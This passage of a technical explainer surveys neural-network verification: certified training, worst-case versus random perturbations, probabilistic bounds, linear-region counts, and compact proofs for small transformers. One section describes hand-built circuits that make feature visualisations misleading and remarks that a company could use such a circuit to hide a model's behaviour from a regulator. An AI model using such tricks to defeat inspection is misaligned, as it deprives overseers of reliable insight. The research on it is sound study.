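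One reason is that some bounds jump when the weights change slightly. For example, a network with one weight w might compute ReLU(x + w) + 1 for x between −1 and 1. Its true minimum is 1 for any w between −1 and 1. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with one of two lines and switches between them at w = 0, so its lower bound on the output is 1 when w is just below 0 and almost 0 when w is just above. The bounds from hBox and CROWN-IBP also jump. Training follows slopes, and the slope on one side of a jump contains no information about the other side.

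DeepZ's bounds have no jumps as the weights change, but they depend on the weights in a complicated way. When the first layer's weights move in a fixed direction, interval bounds follow straight segments, while DeepZ and CROWN bounds follow ratios of polynomials. For two hidden layers of 100 units, the estimated upper limit on the degree of these polynomials is 60,000. Such a function can have many local optima where training gets stuck.

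Looseness by itself does not improve certified accuracy. Jovanović and colleagues widened every interval before each ReLU by a fixed amount on both sides, which keeps the bounds continuous. Certified accuracy fell from 85.4 percent with almost no widening to 80.0 percent with a widening of 1 and 45.4 percent with a widening of 3. The evidence for the other two properties is less direct, because changing a method to improve one property usually made another worse.

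Interval training also changes a network's weights so that interval bounds fit that network more closely, and training with other bounds doesn't have this effect. A method that is loose on an ordinary network can therefore be quite tight on a network trained for it. Melis and colleagues, citing earlier work by Mao and others, call this closeness of fit propagation tightness.

This might suggest that the paradox is only about provability, and that interval training produces networks that are easier to verify but no more robust. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, provide figures to check this. They certified every network with the same complete verifier, whichever bounds were used to train it. They also averaged the training loss over small random changes to the weights, to try to remove its jumps and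 local optima. The table gives certified and attacked accuracy for a small network, in percent.

| Test and radius | Intervals, ordinary training | CROWN, ordinary training | CROWN, smoothed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.1 | 91.23 to 91.23 | 90.04 to 90.08 | 91.53 to 91.79 |
| Digits, 0.3 | 77.23 to 77.27 | 66.69 to 66.70 | 74.28 to 74.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69 to 37.70 | 36.72 to 36.72 | 38.95 to 40.20 |
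| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72 to 25.74 | 22.97 to 22.98 | 22.19 to 22.19 |

No two ranges in any row overlap, so the complete ranking in each row is proved. With ordinary training, the networks trained on intervals are more robust than those trained on CROWN, by more than ten points for digits at 0.3. Ease of verification therefore does not fully explain the paradox.

Smoothing reverses the result at the two smaller radii but not at the larger ones. When both methods used smoothing, CROWN beat intervals in all four tests, although smoothing also made interval training worse. A form of smoothing that needs less computation worked on a network with 1.25 million weights. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it gave a certified accuracy of 59.34 percent, just above the attacked accuracy of 59.05 percent for a leading interval-based method, MTL-IBP, on the same architecture. CROWN training was too computationally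 demanding for the 17-million-weight network on which MTL-IBP reached 63.24 percent. Balauca and colleagues think the paradox may have other causes that smoothing doesn't address.

Most leading methods now avoid the problem by mixing interval bounds with attacks, as AD-CERT does. Their training loss may be neither an upper nor a lower bound on the worst-case loss, but this does not weaken the certificates, because a separate verifier checks the trained network.

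### The best attacked and certified networks

The AD-CERT teacher is far from the strongest network under attack. The RobustBench leader for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is a much larger network, with 75.28 percent accuracy under attack and, according to Bunzel, 93.6 percent on unaltered images. The AD-CERT student is almost 39 points behind it under attack and 40 points on unaltered images.

AD-CERT's certified accuracy of 35.84 percent is the highest that Melis and colleagues list for a ReLU network on this test. SortNet, a different type of network whose outputs cannot change by more than its inputs do, has a certified accuracy of 40.39 percent. This is above the AD-CERT student's attacked accuracy of 36.69 percent, so SortNet is certainly more robust than the student. It may not be more robust than the teacher, whose attacked accuracy is 41.99 percent.

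The separation rule can't rank SortNet against the network that leads under attack either. SortNet classifies 54.84 percent of unaltered images correctly, and its true robust accuracy can't be higher than that. SortNet could therefore be ahead only if the leader's true robust accuracy were at least 20 points below its attacked accuracy. This seems unlikely for a network already tested with AutoAttack, but the k-winners-take-all defence's accuracy fell more than 20 points below its reported value under an attack designed for it.

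## How far is the worst case from typical behaviour?

For inputs with thousands of coordinates, the worst change an attacker can choose may have tens of times the effect of a typical random change of the same size. This gap remains even when we know the exact worst-case value instead of a loose bound, because an attacker can make thousands of small effects add up, while random effects mostly cancel.

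### Why random changes mostly cancel

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. A linear classifier could score the image by adding up these numbers, each multiplied by a weight of 1 or −1, and choose the label by whether the score is positive. If every number changes by ε, either up or down, an attacker who knows the weights can match each change to the sign of its weight and shift the score by 3,072·ε.

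Suppose coin tosses decide the directions instead. The shift is then a sum of 3,072 independent terms, each equally likely to be ε or −ε, so its average is zero. Each term has variance ε², and variances of independent terms add, so the standard deviation of the shift is ε·√3,072, or about 55.4·ε. The attacker's shift is therefore about 55 times the typical random one. At a perturbation radius of 8/255, the two shifts are 96.4 and 1.7.

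Random draws practically never come near the maximum. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for sums of independent terms, n random signs add up to t or more with probability at most e^(−t²/2n). The maximum sum is n, so for n = 3,072 the probability of reaching even half of it is at most e^(−384), or about 10^−167.

The factor of 55 is the largest possible for this many inputs, and it occurs only when all the weights have equal size. In general, the attacker's shift is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and the typical random shift is ε times the square root of the sum of their squares. If only one weight is nonzero, the two shifts are equal. The two measures can therefore rank networks in opposite orders. A classifier with a single weight of 100 has a worst-case shift of 100·ε, about a thirtieth of the first classifier's, but random signs shift its score almost twice as far as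 the first classifier's.

Cancellation also requires independent changes. If all the weights were positive, a camera setting that brightened every pixel by ε would shift the score by the full 3,072·ε with no attacker involved. (The same arithmetic applies to errors that arise in different parts of a network and add up at its output.)

### Flat and curved boundaries

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended this comparison to deep networks, measuring distances instead of shifts. Let r be the length of the smallest change that alters an image's label, and let d be the number of inputs. The paper examines how far one has to move along a random line through the image before the label changes.

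For a linear classifier with two labels, the boundary between the labels is flat. If the shortest route from an input to the boundary has length r, a line from the input at an angle θ to that route reaches the boundary after a distance of r/|cos θ|. When the number of dimensions d is large, a random line is nearly perpendicular to the shortest route, and |cos θ| is typically around 1/√d, so the distance is around √d·r. With 3,072 dimensions, the median distance is about 82·r, and the distance is more than 28·r for 95 percent of random lines.

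*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had earlier calculated that a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs was at least 15 times more robust to random noise than to adversarial noise. The flat-boundary formula roughly agrees, giving a factor of about 21 if at most one random direction in a hundred may cause an error.

Fawzi and colleagues also consider an attacker with partial control, who can choose any change within a random subspace of m dimensions. They prove that the distance needed to fool a linear classifier is then about √(d/m)·r. With control over 1 percent of the dimensions, the attacker needs a change 10 times the minimum. That may still be too small to see in an image, so a mostly random change can be nearly as dangerous as a fully chosen one.

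Deep networks have curved boundaries, and a boundary that curves towards the image could be much closer in most directions than a flat one. Fawzi and colleagues prove that the √(d/m) rule still holds if the boundary is flat enough. They measure flatness by the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side, at the point where that radius is smallest. For a single random direction and 3,072 inputs, this radius has to be at least 15,360 times r.

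Ordinary ReLU networks don't meet this condition. Their boundaries consist of flat pieces that join at kinks, and no ball fits into a kink from the inside. The theorem assumes a smooth boundary, so the evidence for these networks is experimental. Fawzi and colleagues report that their estimates were very accurate for leading image classifiers of the time on several datasets. So the square-root rule is a good first guess for a deep network, but it isn't guaranteed to hold.

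### Proving how often a network fails

When no adversary chooses the inputs, a proof about how often a network fails may be more useful than a proof about every input. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) computes lower and upper bounds on the probability of a bad output, given a distribution over the inputs. Unlike the 3/n rule for random tests that find no failures, these bounds hold with certainty.

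Their algorithm cuts the input region into boxes and runs an ordinary verifier such as CROWN on each one. If the verifier proves that every input in a box is bad, the algorithm adds the box's probability to the lower bound. If it proves that every input is fine, the algorithm subtracts the box's probability from the upper bound. It then cuts the most probable undecided boxes in half and repeats.

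If the small network f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) has uniform inputs and an output above 1 counts as bad, the exact probability of a bad output is 5/16, or 0.3125. A verifier that splits the input square into quadrants can prove that the two with negative x1 contain no bad outputs, so the probability is between 0 and 0.5. Splitting each of the other two into four smaller squares proves that outputs are bad wherever x1 is above 0.5, which raises the lower bound to 0.25. After one more round of splitting, the bounds are 0.281 and 0.375. Only the boxes that the threshold passes through, or where the verifier's bounds are loose, still need further splitting.

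Boetius and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu, the small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. The table gives the percentage of inputs on which three of these networks break a safety property. The exact rates come from an older method that took 4.5 to 12.5 hours per network. The last column comes from a sampling method whose upper limit holds with 99.9 percent confidence.

| Network | Bounds after 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact rate | Limit from sampling |
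|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N4,3 | 0.17 to 2.92 | 0.61 to 2.26 | 1.12 to 1.75 | 1.43 | 3.61 |
| N4,9 | 0.00 to 3.31 | 0.00 to 1.55 | 0.08 to 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| N5,8 | 0.90 to 4.13 | 1.55 to 3.10 | 1.97 to 2.57 | 2.20 | 4.52 |

A yes-or-no verifier would return "violated" for all three networks, although the highest violation rate is about 15 times the lowest. After an hour, no two ranges overlap, so the bounds also prove the full ranking of the networks. The rates are calculated for uniformly distributed inputs, so they measure shares of the input region, not of real encounters between aircraft.

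The method works only for networks with few inputs, because the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. On a fairness test with census data, it finished within 30 minutes for up to seven inputs but reached the one-hour time limit with eight. Making the network larger had little effect, although the larger networks in that test were no better at the task and may not have computed anything more complicated. An image with 3,072 numbers is far too large for the method. For language models, researchers estimate the probability of rare outputs instead of bounding it.

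### Relaxations tightened by sampling

For larger networks, sampling can replace part of the verifier's own calculation. CROWN's lines are only as tight as the lower and upper limits it has for each unit. In *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) run 350,000 random inputs from the perturbation box through the network and record the lowest and highest value at each unit. They use these values as the limits, with or without an extra margin, and leave the rest of the calculation unchanged. Sampled limits are never wider than the true ones, so without a margin the final bound may be false for some inputs.

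In the version without a margin, the guarantee covers all but a small fraction of inputs. After n random draws, the probability is 1 − R^n that at least a share R of all inputs give values above the lowest one sampled. Covering 99.9 percent of inputs with 99 percent confidence therefore takes about 4,600 draws. Marzari and colleagues use this formula for the lower and upper limits together, but it applies to only one limit at a time. Covering both takes about 6,600 draws, which is still easy, and covering every unit in the network at once takes more.

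The version with a margin is meant to cover every input in the box. The margin depends on the gap between the two most extreme sampled values and on how the other values thin out towards that end. If the network has two limits for each of its m units, and each limit is wrong with probability at most p, all the limits are right with probability at least 1 − 2mp. The method assumes that the values near the true extreme follow a regular pattern. A narrow spike that no sample hits would break this assumption, and the data would show no sign of it.

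Marzari and colleagues compared the largest perturbation radius each method could certify, averaged over ten images per network. The digit networks have 1,024 units per layer and the CIFAR-10 network has 2,048.

| Network | CROWN | CROWN with sampled limits | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 layers | 0.0357 | 0.0558 | 1.6 times |
| Digits, 3 layers | 0.0311 | 0.0665 | 2.1 times |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers | 0.0024 | 0.0087 | 3.6 times |

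The gain over newer verifiers, including α-CROWN and β-CROWN, was smaller, between 1.4 and 1.9 times. All these gains are far below the factor of 55 for the linear classifier, because the method tightens the relaxation but is still meant to cover the whole box, including the rare inputs that an attacker would pick.

The stated confidence of at least 99 percent for the whole network is hard to reconcile with the other results. With 1,024 units, 1 − 2mp reaches 0.99 only if p is below about 0.000005. The margin grows roughly in proportion to 1/p, so it would be about 2,000 times as wide as at p = 0.01. But on a digit network of this size, Marzari and colleagues found that their bounds were looser than α-CROWN's once p fell below 0.005. At p = 0.01, the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing about the whole network. The gains in certified radius therefore probably come with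 a much weaker guarantee than 99 percent.

The bounds may still be right in practice, since the formula assumes that errors at different units never coincide. For one image, Marzari and colleagues computed the exact range of all ten outputs of a digit network. The sampled bounds contained all ten ranges and were tighter than α-CROWN's. On 24 hard problems from a verification competition, the standard verifier could not decide six within the time limit. With sampled bounds, it reported all six as safe and took less than a third of the time. Nobody has proved those six answers, so they are best read as strong evidence that a random search would find no violation.

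### What a rare failure means to an attacker

A guarantee that holds for all but a tiny fraction of inputs can be worthless against an attacker. Suppose the score of the linear classifier with 3,072 weights is 554·ε, ten times the typical random shift. By Hoeffding's inequality, changing each input number by ε in a random direction flips the label with probability below e^(−50), or about 2 in 10^22, so no feasible amount of random testing would find an error. An attacker who knows the weights can flip the label on the first attempt with less than a fifth of the permitted change to each number.

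Marzari and colleagues argue that worst-case verification is often too conservative, because a single bad input counts against the network as much as a large unsafe region. This is a good objection when inputs vary by chance. But a small unsafe region protects a network from an attacker only if the region is hard to find, and here an attacker can find it directly from the signs of the weights. In a deep network, an attacker can often use the gradient instead.

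### The most complicated network and the usual one

Worst cases over networks can mislead in the same way as worst cases over inputs. Researchers often measure how complicated a ReLU network's function is by counting its linear regions, the parts of input space within which no unit switches on or off. Montúfar and colleagues showed in 2014 that the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with depth.

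A simple construction shows how. The function

g(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5)

rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Feeding its output into a second copy gives two peaks, a third copy gives four, and each further copy doubles the number again. Twenty copies use 40 units and produce 1,048,576 straight pieces.

Networks with random starting weights look nothing like this. Boris Hanin and David Rolnick proved in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) that the average number of regions along a line segment grows only in proportion to the number of units. For inputs with more dimensions, the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) gives their result as follows. If a network has N units and n inputs, with N larger than n, the expected number of regions is at most of the order of

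(T·N)^n / n!

where T depends on how the weights are distributed. For a fixed number of inputs, this grows as a power of N, not exponentially. The number of layers doesn't appear in the formula. According to the survey, Tseran and Montúfar found similar results in 2021 for maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several linear functions.

Training could in principle make a simple network complicated, so in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick also counted regions while networks learned to read handwritten digits. They counted the regions in planes through the origin and two random training images. The number of regions in such a plane started at about N²/2. Over 20 passes through the data, it fell slightly and then recovered, but it never grew exponentially.

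N²/2 is also roughly the most pieces that N straight lines can cut a plane into, and each unit in a network with one hidden layer contributes one line. So by this measure, the deep networks were about as complicated as shallow ones with the same number of units. The result contradicts any argument that deep networks succeed because they typically produce exponentially many regions, but it is consistent with the 2014 theorem, which is about what a network can do with specially chosen weights.

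A network has few regions along lines and planes, but not necessarily across the whole input space. A digit image has 784 inputs. With 1,000 units and T = 1, the formula gives about 10^421 regions, which is more than the 2^1000 (about 10^301) possible on-off combinations of the units. The formula is therefore vacuous in this case and gives no reason to expect that an exact verifier could list the regions.

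### When a counterexample is built by hand

Impossibility proofs often rely on a specially constructed network, which can refute a claim about all networks without showing how trained ones behave. One example concerns feature visualisation, a method for finding out what a unit in an image classifier responds to. Researchers start from random noise, adjust the image until the unit's output is as large as possible, and then look at the result.

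Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks that produce misleading feature visualisations. In one design, a unit responds to feathers in ordinary photographs, but its visualisation shows a doughnut. A small added classifier distinguishes photographs from the artificial images that arise during visualisation, with 99.49 percent accuracy. The circuit then outputs the signal from a feather unit for photographs and from a doughnut unit otherwise. Installing such circuits throughout the last layer of the image classifier Inception-V1 reduced its accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. In another network, they made all 512 units of a layer produce nearly the same visualisation, with no loss of accuracy.

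They also prove a general limit. Someone who knows only where a function reaches its minimum and maximum, and the two values there, can always predict the midpoint and be wrong by at most half the range. No other rule has a better guarantee, even if the function is monotone or convex. For example, on inputs from 0 to 1, the functions

x and 0.01·x + 99·ReLU(x − 0.99)

both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1. At x = 0.9, they equal 0.9 and 0.009. Both are increasing and convex, so knowing that about a function would not help to tell them apart.

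The theorem also covers networks trained to minimise error on data. It shows that for every such network there is another in the same class with the same extremes and very different behaviour elsewhere, but it doesn't give the probability that training produces the one whose extremes are misleading. Linear-region counts show how large the gap between what is possible and what is typical can be.

Geirhos and colleagues also studied an ordinary network, the unmodified Inception-V1. They compared how strongly its units responded to photographs of a class and to the visualisation for that class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In many early and middle layers, photographs of cats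 were about as similar to visualisations of cats as to photographs of pizzas.

This is much better evidence about trained networks than the hand-built circuits are, but it comes from one network, one visualisation method and only last-layer units. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. The measurement supports that conclusion for this network's intermediate steps. It doesn't show that the visualisations misidentify what the final units detect, because the network can reach the same correct answer for two images through different intermediate steps.

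The hand-built circuits matter more when someone has a motive to build them. For instance, a company could use one to hide part of a model's behaviour from a regulator who relies on visualisations. The regulator would then need to know whether such a circuit is possible, even if ordinary training rarely produces one.

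## Why do worst-case errors grow as a network's parts are combined?

Worst-case errors grow because a proof that bounds a network's parts separately has to allow for every part's error doing the most harm at the same time. In a trained network, the errors usually point in unrelated directions and partly cancel. A proof can exclude the worst combination only by showing why it can't occur, and showing this may take as much computation as the proof was meant to save.

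Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem with a very simple task in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers, worked out how the models did it, and used that explanation to prove lower bounds on accuracy. Each number is between 0 and 63, so there are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. That is few enough to run them all and compare every bound with the true accuracy, which averages 0.9992 across the models.

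### How the models find the largest number

Each model has a single attention head, the part of a transformer that sets how much each position in the input counts. The head gives every position a score that depends on the number there and on the final number in the sequence. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. Each number in the sequence makes a positive or negative contribution to each of the 64 possible answers, and the head takes the weighted average of these contributions. The final number also adds a small direct contribution. The model's answer is the one with the highest total.

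In the trained models, a number that is larger than another by one gets an attention score about 1.24 higher, and so 3.4 times the weight. For the sequence 10, 7, 12, 11, the number 12 gets about 73 percent of the weight and 11 gets 21 percent. The head mostly copies what it attends to, so the model outputs 12. Sequences whose two largest numbers are close together are the hardest to prove correct.

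### Pure sequences

A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, which is also why a convex network reaches its maximum at a corner of its input region. Applying this fact directly gives a lower bound of zero on accuracy here, because a model that put all its weight on a wrong number would fail. The proof therefore has to use the limits on what values the weights can take.

Gross and colleagues use pure sequences, which contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the final one and one other. A pure sequence is adjacent to an input if it has the same largest and final numbers and uses only numbers from that input. For the input 20, 35, 50, 10, the adjacent pure sequences include 20, 20, 50, 10 and 35, 35, 50, 10. If the model is right on all the adjacent pure sequences, it is right on the input.

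The reason is short if we leave out the small effects of position. Take any wrong answer, and let D be its lead over the right one. Then

D = (sum of w·v) / (sum of w) + d,

where w is a number's weight before the division, v is how far that number favours the wrong answer, and d is the direct contribution of the final number. The sum of the weights is positive, so D has the same sign as the sum of w·(v + d), in which every number has its own separate term. Let F be the total for 50 and 10, and let s and t be the terms for 20 and 35. The two pure sequences give F + 2s and F + 2t. Their average is F + s + t, which is the total for the actual input. If both are negative, so is the average, and the wrong answer loses.

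The number of pure sequences grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens (here, the numbers from 0 to 63), so Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof. It takes about 2^25 operations, compared with 2^47 for running every input. Part of the reduction comes from computing the model's internal tables once and reusing them. The proved accuracy is 0.9531, a little below the true accuracy, because the proof also assumes the worst order of the numbers and counts an input as wrong if any adjacent pure sequence might fail.

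The advantage is much greater for longer inputs. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, running every input would take about 2^148 operations, but the cubic proof takes less than two minutes and gives an average bound of 0.884.

### Setting unexplained parts to their worst values

Researchers often test an explanation of a network by ablation, which means replacing a part the explanation treats as unimportant with a neutral value, such as zero. When Gross and colleagues zeroed the effect of position on the attention scores, average accuracy was practically unchanged at 0.9993. This is good evidence that the part hardly matters, but it doesn't prove anything about the model with the part left in.

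A proof can instead use pessimal ablation, which sets each unexplained part to the most harmful value it takes on any input and then checks whether the model still gives the right answer. The part's real value can't be more harmful, so an answer that is right under pessimal ablation is also right in the real model. The resulting accuracy is therefore a lower bound on the model's real accuracy, which means the method can overestimate the model's error rate but not underestimate it.

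Faster proofs make worst-case assumptions about more parts. The sub-cubic proof groups all possible third numbers that are far enough below the largest number and assumes the worst of them, instead of checking each one. For each largest number, it also assumes the worst direct contribution any final number could make, even if that number isn't in the sequence. It simply counts a sequence as wrong if another number is too close to the largest.

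| Proof | Proved accuracy, average of 151 models | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 0.9992 | 2^47 |
| Cubic | 0.9531 | 2^25 |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2^21 |
| Sub-cubic, without the mean+diff step | 0.349 | 2^21 |

The sub-cubic proof allows for errors on 29.8 percent of inputs, when the true rate is 0.08 percent.

### The mean+diff step

The last two rows of the table differ only in how the proof combines parts that share a variable. Suppose we want the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z), but checking every combination of x, y and z would take too long. We could add the minimum of f to the minimum of g, but the two minima may occur at different values of y.

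In this example, x and z each have two possible values, so f and g each have two possible values for every y.

| | y = 1 | y = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| f(x, y) | 10 or 12 | 0 or 4 |
| Mean of f over x | 11 | 2 |
| g(y, z) | 0 or 1 | 10 or 11 |

The true minimum of f + g is 10, which occurs at both values of y. The minimums of f and g are both 0, so adding them gives a bound of 0. Reaching that bound would require y to be 2 in f and 1 in g at once.

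The mean+diff step subtracts the mean from f and adds it to g before taking minimums. The mean plus g is at least 11 when y = 1 and at least 12 when y = 2, so its minimum is 11. The rest of f, its difference from the mean, is never below −2, so the bound is 11 − 2 = 9. This is slightly loose because the minimum of 11 occurs at y = 1 and the difference of −2 only at y = 2, but most of f is now evaluated at the same y as g.

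The bound holds for any f and g, but it's close to the true value only if f varies little with x. In the transformers, the direct contribution depends on the final number and on the answer whose score it changes. Gross and colleagues had found that it varies little with the final number, so the proof can move its mean into the attention head's calculation for the same answer. Steps like this doubled the proved accuracy with almost no extra computation.

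### Small errors in four matrices

The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. Their product is almost entirely one simple pattern, in which the score depends on the size of the number. This pattern is on average 620 times as strong as the next. A proof can calculate the main pattern exactly and bound the rest. But multiplying out large matrices takes a lot of computation, so Gross and colleagues tried to bound the rest from the four matrices separately.

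Attention weights depend only on differences between scores in the same row, so the table gives several bounds on how much the remainder could change such a difference in one model. A matrix's largest stretch is the greatest factor by which it lengthens any vector, and its overall size is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

| Calculation | Largest difference in a row |
|---|---|
| Multiplying out all four matrices (true value) | 1.85 |
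| Largest stretch of the whole product | 10.7 |
| Product of the four largest stretches | 43 |
| Largest row differences, one matrix at a time | 97 |
| Product of the four overall sizes | 2,732 |

On the same scale, raising a number by one raises its score by about 7, so the true error is about a quarter of the difference between neighbouring numbers' scores. An error of 97 would equal the difference in score between numbers about 14 apart, so a proof that allowed for it couldn't show that the model attends more to 40 than to 30. An error of 2,732 is more than six times the difference in score between 0 and 63, so a proof that allowed for it couldn't show any preference for larger numbers.

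Multiplying the largest stretches gives a loose bound because the product is reached only if each matrix's output points in the direction that the next matrix lengthens most. For example, one matrix might double horizontal lengths and halve vertical ones, and the next might do the reverse. Together they leave every vector unchanged, but the product of their largest stretches is 4. After ten such pairs, the bound is about a million, while the true factor is still 1. The slack in linear relaxations can build up with depth in the same way.

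The size of this error bound greatly affects the accuracy a proof can certify. Proofs that multiplied some of the matrices together certified an average accuracy of 0.675, while those that used the one-at-a-time row differences certified 0.316. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors in a network don't build up. If so, more research into how the network works wouldn't necessarily tighten the proof.

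### What the proofs establish

The bounds depend more on the explanations than on the models. All the models are highly accurate, so a bound of 0.35 mostly reflects how much accuracy the proof lost by replacing the real calculation with a simpler one.

If that is right, a model that fits the simple explanation more closely should get a tighter bound from the same type of proof. Gross and colleagues measured the fit by how many times stronger the main pattern in the attention scores is than the next one. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, the fitted line was

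proved accuracy / true accuracy = 0.00020 × (strength ratio) + 0.44, with R² = 0.41.

A strength ratio higher by 100 is associated with a bound about two percentage points higher, and the ratio accounts for 41 percent of the variation between models. The trend also appeared in four other sets of models with longer sequences or more possible numbers, where R² was between 0.22 and 0.42. These proofs all have the same length, so differences in length can't explain the trend. This supports the qualitative conclusion that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds, although much of the variation has other causes.

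Comparing different types of proof gives the opposite trend. Proofs that rely more on the explanation give worse bounds, because they are shorter and leave out more of the calculation. A low bound from a short proof is therefore weak evidence against the explanation behind it.

Another limitation, shared with other verifiers, is that the proofs apply to exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. Gross and colleagues leave this gap to future work.

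### Proofs for other networks

Later proofs cover networks with ReLU units, which these transformers lack. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied transformers that add two numbers a and b modulo 59, meaning that they give the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. They found that the ReLU layer approximates an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c)),

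where φ runs from −π to π, c is a possible answer and k is one of a few frequencies the model uses. The right side is largest when c is the correct sum. Each unit contributes the area of one rectangle under the curve.

For four frequencies in one model, the rectangles missed the integral by 3 to 5 percent. The proved bounds on this error were 48 to 70 percent, or 11 to 16 times the actual errors. The proof assumes that the curve moves away from each rectangle as steeply as possible, and it adds up the errors as if they all had the same sign. In the real model, errors above and below the curve partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues didn't know how to calculate this cancellation efficiently. The bounds are still informative because they are below 100 percent, and computing them takes far less work than checking every pair of inputs.

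A proof can also help to choose between explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, point out that two earlier groups had given conflicting accounts of how small networks learn to combine permutations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, proposed a third that combined parts of both. For permutations of five objects, it led to a proof that was three times faster than running the model on every input and guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the models. They couldn't get a useful bound from either earlier explanation alone. This is good evidence that the new explanation is more complete for the models where the bound is high. For the rest, the explanation may be wrong or the proof may be too loose.

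Other researchers have proved narrower claims. In *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (2025), Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron developed an algorithm that can prove that a string "overwhelms" a transformer, meaning that no text added after it, up to a set length, can affect the output. They tested it on a one-layer model with a ReLU layer. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses automatic solvers to check claims about small circuits inside a transformer, over a stated set of inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends findings about one input to a bounded region around it in pretrained transformers. Restricting the circuit or the inputs leaves fewer errors to combine, but the conclusion covers less of the model's behaviour.

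*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) applied certificates to much larger models, including Llama-3.2-3B. The method replaces each transformer block with a simpler version, bounds the error in each block, and combines these bounds using Lipschitz constants. Later blocks can magnify earlier errors, as layers do in a linear relaxation, so small errors in every block don't guarantee a useful bound for the whole model.

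### Estimates that assume independence

One way to avoid this growth is to stop bounding the worst case and assume instead that unexplained errors are unrelated. Gross and colleagues suggest this as a possible remedy, citing the Alignment Research Center's work on heuristic arguments. A heuristic argument is a way to estimate a quantity from the structure of a calculation, assuming that the calculation's parts are independent unless there is a known reason they aren't.

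The product of the four matrices' overall sizes is 1,932, which is an upper bound on the overall size of their product. If their directions were unrelated, each of the three multiplications would reduce the expected size by a factor of about √32, because the vectors passing between the matrices have 32 entries. Dividing 1,932 by 32^1.5 gives 10.7, and the true size is about 12. Across all 151 models, the same calculation gives 10.4 on average, compared with a true average of 13.1. The estimate is far closer than the bound, but it is too low, so a proof couldn't use it as an upper bound.

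The same approach can estimate the average output of the small network f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) without sampling. If x1 and x2 are uniform between −1 and 1, the input to each ReLU has mean 0 and variance 2/3. If we treat that input as normally distributed, each ReLU has an average output of √(2/3)/√(2π), or about 0.326. The estimate for the whole network is then about 0.651, close to the true average of 0.667.

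The Alignment Research Center has turned this idea into a general conjecture, the matching sampling principle. The Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a first version. For every network architecture there should be an estimator, and for every setting of the weights there should be an explanation that helps it, no longer than a fixed multiple of the length of the list of weights. Given this explanation and the time to run the network N times, the estimator should have a squared error no greater than the variance of the output divided by N, which is the expected squared error from averaging N random samples.

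This version has a loophole, because the explanation could just contain the answer. The revised version gives the network a second input, c, and requires the estimator to match sampling on average over random values of c, since a short explanation can't contain the answers for all of them.

The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", a term the Center has not formally defined. Roughly, it has to deduce its estimate from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples. Suppose an explanation suggests an average output of 0 for a network with n-bit inputs, and the estimator then runs the network on 100 inputs and the output is 1 each time. The estimator should return 100/2^n, instead of the 1 that ordinary sampling would give, because there is no structural reason to expect the other inputs to behave the same way.

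The principle now has some support for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) tracks means, covariances and higher-order statistics from layer to layer. It proves that, at a fixed depth and for sufficiently small errors, this method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. With four hidden layers of 256 units, the method beat sampling across a wide range of computing budgets, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. The paper also conjectures that the squared error, relative to the output's variance, grows only as a power of the number of layers, whereas worst-case bounds often grow exponentially.

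### The objection that estimates carry no guarantee

An estimate that assumes independence can be badly wrong without any warning. The Center's own example is a catastrophe that occurs only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−18. About three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities, while observing the catastrophe directly would take around 10^18. But if the three conditions always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, and the estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion. The worst-case bound is one in a million in both cases, because the three conditions can't all hold more often than any one of them does.

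False explanations create a similar problem. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues require their verifier to give a valid bound even if the explanation it receives is wrong. They point out that a verifier that trusted the explanation would be unsound, because the explanation could overstate the model's accuracy.

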